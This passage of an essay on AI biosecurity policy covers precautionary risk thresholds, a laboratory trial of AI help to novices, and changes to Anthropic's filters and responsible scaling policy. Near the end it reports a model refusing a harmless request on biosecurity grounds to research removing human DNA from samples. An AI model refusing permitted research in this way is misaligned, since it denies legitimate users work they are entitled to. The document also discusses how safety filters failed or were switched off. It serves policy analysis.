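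This caution made work harder for some biologists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. The programme gives vetted customers a less restricted service, but only at selected institutions that have agreements with OpenAI. A student or a small laboratory could have an equally good reason to use it and still not qualify.

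OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. OpenAI also treated the model's reasoning version as High, again without definitive evidence, and explained the decision in almost the same words as before.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can try to replace "cannot rule out" with an estimate by comparing novices who have AI with novices who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

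The participants worked on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told the participants what to achieve but not how. The AI models' safety filters were switched off.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
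| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and superforecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The gap between the groups was larger for growing cells, but it could have arisen by chance. The models could give useful step-by-step instructions for that task, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

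Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. The AI group also made more progress at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

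The burden of proof matters so much because the trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both 1, meaning no effect, and 2, meaning that AI doubled people's chances. The trial therefore does not prove that AI helped or rule out a doubling, though it makes a tripling unlikely. But the companies' thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help without giving a number, so even a perfect estimate would not have shown whether a model had crossed them.

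The trial could also have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

### How attackers differ from the participants

The trial was in some ways easier than preparing an attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing. The researchers simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. Success in the trial would therefore not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

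In other ways it made the work harder. Participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might work for years. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that laboratory skills are hard to learn without a teacher. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a motivated person can sometimes learn such skills, but it doesn't show how many others failed, and chemistry may be a poor guide to biology.

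A trial also cannot measure whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack, because researchers choose the participants and pay them to take part. Suppose that 100 people would attempt an attack over some period and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that number rises to 0.14. If twice as many people also try because an attack now looks feasible, it rises to 0.28. A trial can help estimate only the first of these increases.

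Experts are also a concern. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The physician Céline Gounder counts five cases in *Anthropic report* (2026). Research that could support a weapons programme may have an innocent purpose, so these cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But an expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI might help a scientist in ways that a trial with undergraduates would not reveal.

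Trials done on computers are easier to run but don't test laboratory skill. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices to answer written questions and complete programming tasks. This design can show whether AI supplies knowledge that people lack, but not whether they could do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

### The evidence dilemma

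The International AI Safety Report, an assessment for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem the companies faced. Its 2026 edition explains that acting early may lead to unnecessary measures, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting is especially awkward with AI because the systems keep changing while researchers study them.

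The novice trial, for example, measured the effect of mid-2025 models. It ended on 22 August 2025, but its results did not come out until February 2026, when companies were already selling newer models. GPT-5 appeared while the trial was still running.

Anthropic (2026) says that biological risk is now in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. These results do not show that the risk is high either, because the tests do not measure whether a person could do the work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but thought the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

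A filter avoids the worst of the dilemma because a company can switch it off in a day, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic or make people forget how to cause one. Using a model behind a filter while testing continues resembles the containment that biologists adopted after Asilomar. Like a pause, though, this keeps options open only if the company learns from the testing and is willing to act on the results.

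### Strengths and weaknesses of the rule

The rule is most protective when a model's abilities grow faster than the evidence about them. In August 2026, Anthropic said its assessments showed that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. The company already had more than a year's experience with filters. If it had waited for such a finding before building its first ones, it would have had to delay the model or release it with untested protection. This supports the decision to prepare early, though it does not show that Opus 4 was dangerous.

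But ignorance alone can satisfy the rule. Suppose that ten novices attempt a task with a model's help and all fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If 300 people try and all fail, the corresponding limit is only 1%. One company might therefore have to restrict a model that another could release freely, simply because the first had tested fewer people. As with RAND's study of human extinction, "we could not rule it out" is more informative after a serious attempt to do so. If safeguards are expensive, the rule gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly, but also to choose tests that their models are likely to fail.

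The rule also leaves out costs. If safeguards cost legitimate users $50 million a year and an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage, the safeguards are worth having only if they lower the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 20,000. A company that knows only that it can't rule out the danger doesn't know whether its safeguards do this. That hardly matters for an inexpensive filter that blocks few people, but it matters a great deal if the company blocks most biology questions.

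One company's safeguards can block harmless research, and they do not bind other companies. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's test in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to research a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. Four leading models whose weights anyone can download all answered, and an expert rated two of the answers above that of Anthropic's older Opus 5. The test used a single harmless question, so it does not show that the downloadable models would help with a weapon. If they would, Anthropic's filters would mainly send attackers to other models, much as a ban on mirror bacteria in one country could leave the work to other countries.

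### Revisions to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly for this reason. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also stopped defining future protections as numbered safety levels and now calls for a strong argument that a model is safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

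In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company says its models may significantly help relevant attackers yet do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that they did not meet the old one. Making a vague threshold clearer is reasonable, but a trigger is a weaker commitment if a company can change it as its models get close to meeting it.

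Anthropic later concluded that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached the new threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this judgement relied mostly on tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's ability to help with chemical weapons. If so few people look for a dangerous ability and don't find it, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

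How much a trigger reduces risk also depends on how well the safeguards it sets off work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological filters had not covered the systems that about 50,000 people, mostly outside contractors, used to give feedback on its models. A search of the 133 million exchanges found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had overlooked these systems in its February 2026 risk report, an example of argument failure, and it later raised its estimate of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

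### Whether evidence has loosened any safeguard

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that sent almost all biology questions to the less capable Opus 5. The clearest relaxation of such a safeguard so far came on 7 August, when Anthropic introduced a more precise filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new filter cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

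Anthropic relaxed this safeguard because it had learned more about its filter, though it still thought that Fable 5 could significantly help an attacker. By contrast, the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments suggested that most of the research was safer than biologists had feared.

In its 2025 decision, Anthropic said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model did not need them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, instead promises "equally or more robust measures over time" against the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The details of the protections can change, but the policy specifies no result that would let the company lower the overall level of protection.

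A company could specify such a result in advance, just as it specifies a trigger. It could promise to reduce its safeguards if a trial showed that AI raises novices' success by less than half. For work as hard as the core tasks, the trial would have to be large. If 5% of people succeeded in both groups, researchers would need about 900 people in each to rule out an increase of half or more with 95% confidence. For a task that 55% of people complete, the same share that succeeded at growing cells, about 40 in each group would be enough. Small trials of single steps could therefore finish before a model is out of date, though researchers would learn less from them about whether anyone could complete the whole project.
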